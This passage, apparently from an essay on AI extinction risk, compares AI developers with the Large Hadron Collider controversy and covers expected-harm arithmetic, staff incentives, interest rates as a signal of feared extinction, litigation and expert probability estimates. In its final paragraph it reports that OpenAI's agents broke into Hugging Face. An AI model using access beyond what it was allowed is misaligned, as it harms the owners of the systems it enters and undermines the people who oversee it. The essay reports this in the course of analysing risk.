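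If the people who run the company, their staff and their families number 100,000, a 1% chance of extinction means 1,000 expected deaths among them. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths add $10 billion to the $20 billion the group already had reason to care about. The total is still less than 0.004% of the expected harm. This estimate leaves out people who own shares through pension funds, who would make the total much larger but don't decide which models to train.

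Some people would also accept a real chance of death in exchange for a fortune or a place in history. A founder who took a 1-in-1,000 risk of killing everyone on those terms would impose that risk on everyone else, with 8.2 million expected deaths. Founders who expect a competitor to build the same system anyway have even less reason to stop, because stopping might not save their own lives.

Staff who privately disagree have little to gain from saying so. In Johnson's example, a worried physicist who speaks out looks foolish if the experiment goes ahead safely. If it is cancelled, nobody will ever know whether the physicist was right, and colleagues will resent the lost opportunity. If the world ends, the physicist gains nothing from having been right. An AI engineer faces much the same choice, although a smaller accident might prove the engineer right before a catastrophe.

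### Whether interest rates show the fear

Share prices reveal little about the risk of extinction, but interest rates might reveal more. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out that people who doubt they will be alive in 30 years have less reason to save for then. To attract savings, lenders would have to offer higher interest rates and charge borrowers more.

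For example, suppose people would lend for a year at 2% above inflation if they were sure to survive. If they thought there was a 1% chance that everyone would die before repayment, they would want about 3% above inflation, since 1.02 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.03. A yearly extinction risk of 1% therefore raises the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, by roughly one percentage point. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes that beliefs about AI should also affect assets with no direct link to AI, such as US Treasury bonds.

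Hopes for AI should also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer later save less and borrow more now. Chow and colleagues found that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was far off or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. AI's rapid progress since then makes the second explanation more plausible, but investors could have been wrong about the timing and still right that extinction was unlikely.

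Interest rates are hard to interpret in any case. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't one thing. For instance, people might save more instead of less if growth brought new goods worth waiting for. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that rates could also rise if people expect richer households to control more of the AI and so compete for wealth before it arrives. High rates would therefore be weak evidence that investors feared extinction. Low rates are better evidence that they didn't, but even frightened people may keep saving, because someone who spends all their savings over a 1% risk will be poor in the other 99% of cases.

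A perfectly accurate interest rate would also do very little to discipline an AI company. It would make borrowing more expensive for everyone, including hospitals and supermarkets, and a reckless developer would pay no more for the risk than a careful one.

### What AI adds to the collider case

The LHC had no shareholders and sold nothing, yet its supporters assessed its safety themselves and played down small risks. AI companies have the same reasons to be optimistic, plus the prospect of enormous profits. Commercial pressure probably makes the problem worse, but the collider case suggests that removing that pressure would not be enough to solve it.

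There was also only one LHC, so an order that bound CERN would have ended the danger, whereas an order against one AI developer would leave its competitors free to continue. On the other hand, the leading American AI companies would be easier to bring to court. Johnson thinks American courts could have heard a suit against CERN, but Sancho and Wagner never properly served CERN with legal papers. AI companies have themselves also warned about catastrophic risks, which might make it harder for a judge to dismiss a plaintiff's fear as speculative. A plaintiff would still have to persuade the judge to stop an activity just because it is dangerous, which courts rarely do.

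AI developers also take the risk repeatedly. Much of the uncertainty about the LHC concerned a single set of physical laws, so if one high-energy collision was safe, most of the others probably were too. Each new AI model is a different system, so the safety of the last one is much weaker evidence that the next will be safe. If each training run had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, 100 runs would have about a 9.5% chance of causing at least one.

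The largest difference is the estimated probability of disaster. Even most of the LHC's critics thought disaster was unlikely. For AI, Dario Amodei has given figures between 10% and 25%, and the median expert in a 2023 survey said 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that critics can't dismiss the concern as an obsession with tiny probabilities, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, and they could be far too high. But at 10%, the possibility of a subtle error in a safety proof hardly matters, though it would matter again if a company claimed that its next model had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe.

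A loss can be one-shot without any of these differences, as the collider case shows. It is a purer example than AI because a collider that could destroy the Earth might give no warning, and years of safe operation would look the same whether the collider was harmless or disaster had been avoided by luck. AI systems, by contrast, have already failed in smaller ways, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and developers changed their tests as a result.
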